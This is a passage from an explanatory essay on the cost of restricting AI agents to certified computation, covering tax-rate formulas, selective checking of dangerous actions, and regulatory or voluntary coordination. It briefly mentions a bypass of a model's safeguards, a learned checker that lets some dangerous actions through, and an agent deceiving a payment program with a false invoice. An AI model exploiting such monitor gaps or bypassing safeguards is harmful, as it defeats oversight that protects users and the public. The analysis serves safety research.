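But in these cases the buyer gets the benefit. A certificate against mindcrime would instead protect minds inside the computation, and a certificate against misuse mostly protects strangers. A customer who cares only about the finished work has no reason to pay more for either, so Leike's argument is strongest for these harms, which are also the hardest to certify against.

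Leike makes an exception for AI systems that do alignment research, because they don't have to compete for customers. If this research would need computing power worth 1% of the cost of developing the next model without any tax, a 1,000% tax would raise that to 11%. He thinks that multiples of 10 or even 100 could be acceptable in some cases. At 3.25 times the cost, an AI researcher limited to certified computation would need 3.25% of the next model's development budget. If it had to run on sparse networks, it would need between one and ten times that whole budget. Leike adds that delay still matters, because developers would have to slow down or pause if alignment research arrived after the models it was meant for.

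### Whether stronger models pay less

One reason to expect the capability loss to shrink is that, when agents had to commit to their plans in advance, the two strongest models lost only about half as much as the other three.

Young's theory suggests when this should happen. It treats safety and each capability as directions in the space of a network's internal states. The tax rate $\tau$ measures how much of the safety direction lies within the directions used for capabilities. At 0, training can make the model safer without affecting any of them, and at 1, every gain in safety changes some capability. Under the theory's assumptions, a model whose internal state has $d$ numbers has a tax rate of roughly

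$$\tau \approx \tau_0 + \frac{m}{d}$$

where $m$ is the number of capabilities that overlap with safety only because the model has to squeeze many features into limited space. A larger model has more room, so this part shrinks. The other part, $\tau_0$, comes from real connections in the data, and no increase in size removes it. With $\tau_0 = 0.1$ and $m = 50$, enlarging the internal state from 1,000 numbers to 10,000 lowers the rate from 0.15 to 0.105. If $m$ grows in proportion to $d$, the rate doesn't fall at all.

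Young proposes plotting the tax on each task against model size to distinguish crowding, where the tax keeps falling, from real conflict, where it levels off. Predicting people is a likely example of real conflict for certification, because the accuracy that makes a model useful may also make it suspect. But the theory covers training that changes a model's behaviour, not work that an external checker rejects.

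Two things can offset a certified-only agent's gains from better models. Larger networks are generally harder to verify, so an agent that needs certificates for its own network may have to use a smaller one. Stronger agents also take on longer tasks. If a new model halves the chance that a rejection ends the task at each step, but users give it tasks with twice as many steps, rejections will end about the same share of tasks as before.

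The clearest reductions so far have come from better checkers. When Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology classifier, it reduced what Christiano calls the tax, because users regained capability while the company kept the restriction. A proof checker that begins to accept safe programs it used to reject has the same effect without letting more harm through.

### Checking only the dangerous actions

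An expensive check costs little overall if few actions need it. If a share $p$ of actions needs a check that makes them $c$ times as expensive, and the others run as usual, the total cost is multiplied by

$$1 + p(c - 1)$$

A check that multiplies the compute an action needs by 50 would be ruinous if applied to every action. Applied to 1% of actions, it multiplies total compute by 1.49, an increase of about half. Applied to 0.1%, it adds about 5%.

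The result depends on identifying the 1% of actions that are dangerous. Suppose a quick learned checker catches 99% of them but also flags 8.5% of the harmless ones, the rate reported for the first stage of Claude Code's auto mode. Then about 9.4% of all actions go to the compute-intensive check, and the total compute is 5.6 times the original. Out of a million actions, 10,000 would be dangerous, and 100 of those would run with no further check.

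Those 100 actions also break the original rule, because judging an action to be probably harmless doesn't certify it. Selective checking meets the rule only if the quick check is sound.

Designers can sometimes arrange this by controlling access. If only one small program has the key to a company's bank account, the rest of the agent can't make a payment. Nobody has to predict which actions involve payments, and designers can concentrate the compute-heavy check on the program with the key. For payments, this reduces the checking needed and still follows the rule. The agent could still do harm in other ways, for example by giving the program a false invoice, so the certificate would also have to cover what the program accepts.

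No such arrangement would work for mindcrime, because taking away a key doesn't stop an agent from simulating someone. Every computation would need clearance, and the calculation would work only if a sound check that takes little compute cleared nearly all of them. Without such a check, $p$ approaches 1 and the full factor of 50 applies.

### Making rivals pay as well

If every developer had to run only certified computation, none would lose customers to an unrestricted rival. The Linux kernel applies such a rule on a small scale by requiring every eBPF program to pass the same verifier. Large buyers could create a similar rule by refusing to buy agents without certificates, although a buyer whose competitors use cheaper, uncertified agents would face the same competitive pressure as the developers.

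Governments have shown that they can act quickly. In June 2026 the United States imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after Amazon's researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic had to suspend both models worldwide and that the government lifted the controls 19 days later. Fable 5 returned with a stricter classifier, which government researchers had tested. The suspension lasted almost exactly as long as Fable 5's lead over GPT-5.5 Pro, when that lead is converted to time. Because the controls applied to two models from one company, they set back Anthropic but not its rivals.

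Companies can also coordinate voluntarily. After the suspension, Anthropic worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a shared way to judge the severity of a bypass of a model's safeguards and decide how developers should respond. Shared definitions would make a common standard easier to write, but they don't oblige anybody to give up capability.

An international agreement would go further, but in the Safeguarded AI plan, Ammann judged that a timely one had become less likely. It would also be hard to police. An inspector can check a certificate quickly, but a valid certificate for one program doesn't show that a company ran nothing else. The inspector would need a reliable record of everything the company's chips had computed, or chips that can run only code that comes with a proof. Tegmark and Omohundro proposed such chips, but nobody has deployed them at this scale.

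The size of the lag affects how much policing an agreement needs. If certification delayed developers by two months, a company that secretly dropped it would gain about as much as leading developers routinely gain and lose against each other. If it delayed them by three years, one company that cheated could overtake everyone who complied, and few governments would sign without very strong inspection. Research that shortens the lag would also make it easier to get rivals to accept what remains.
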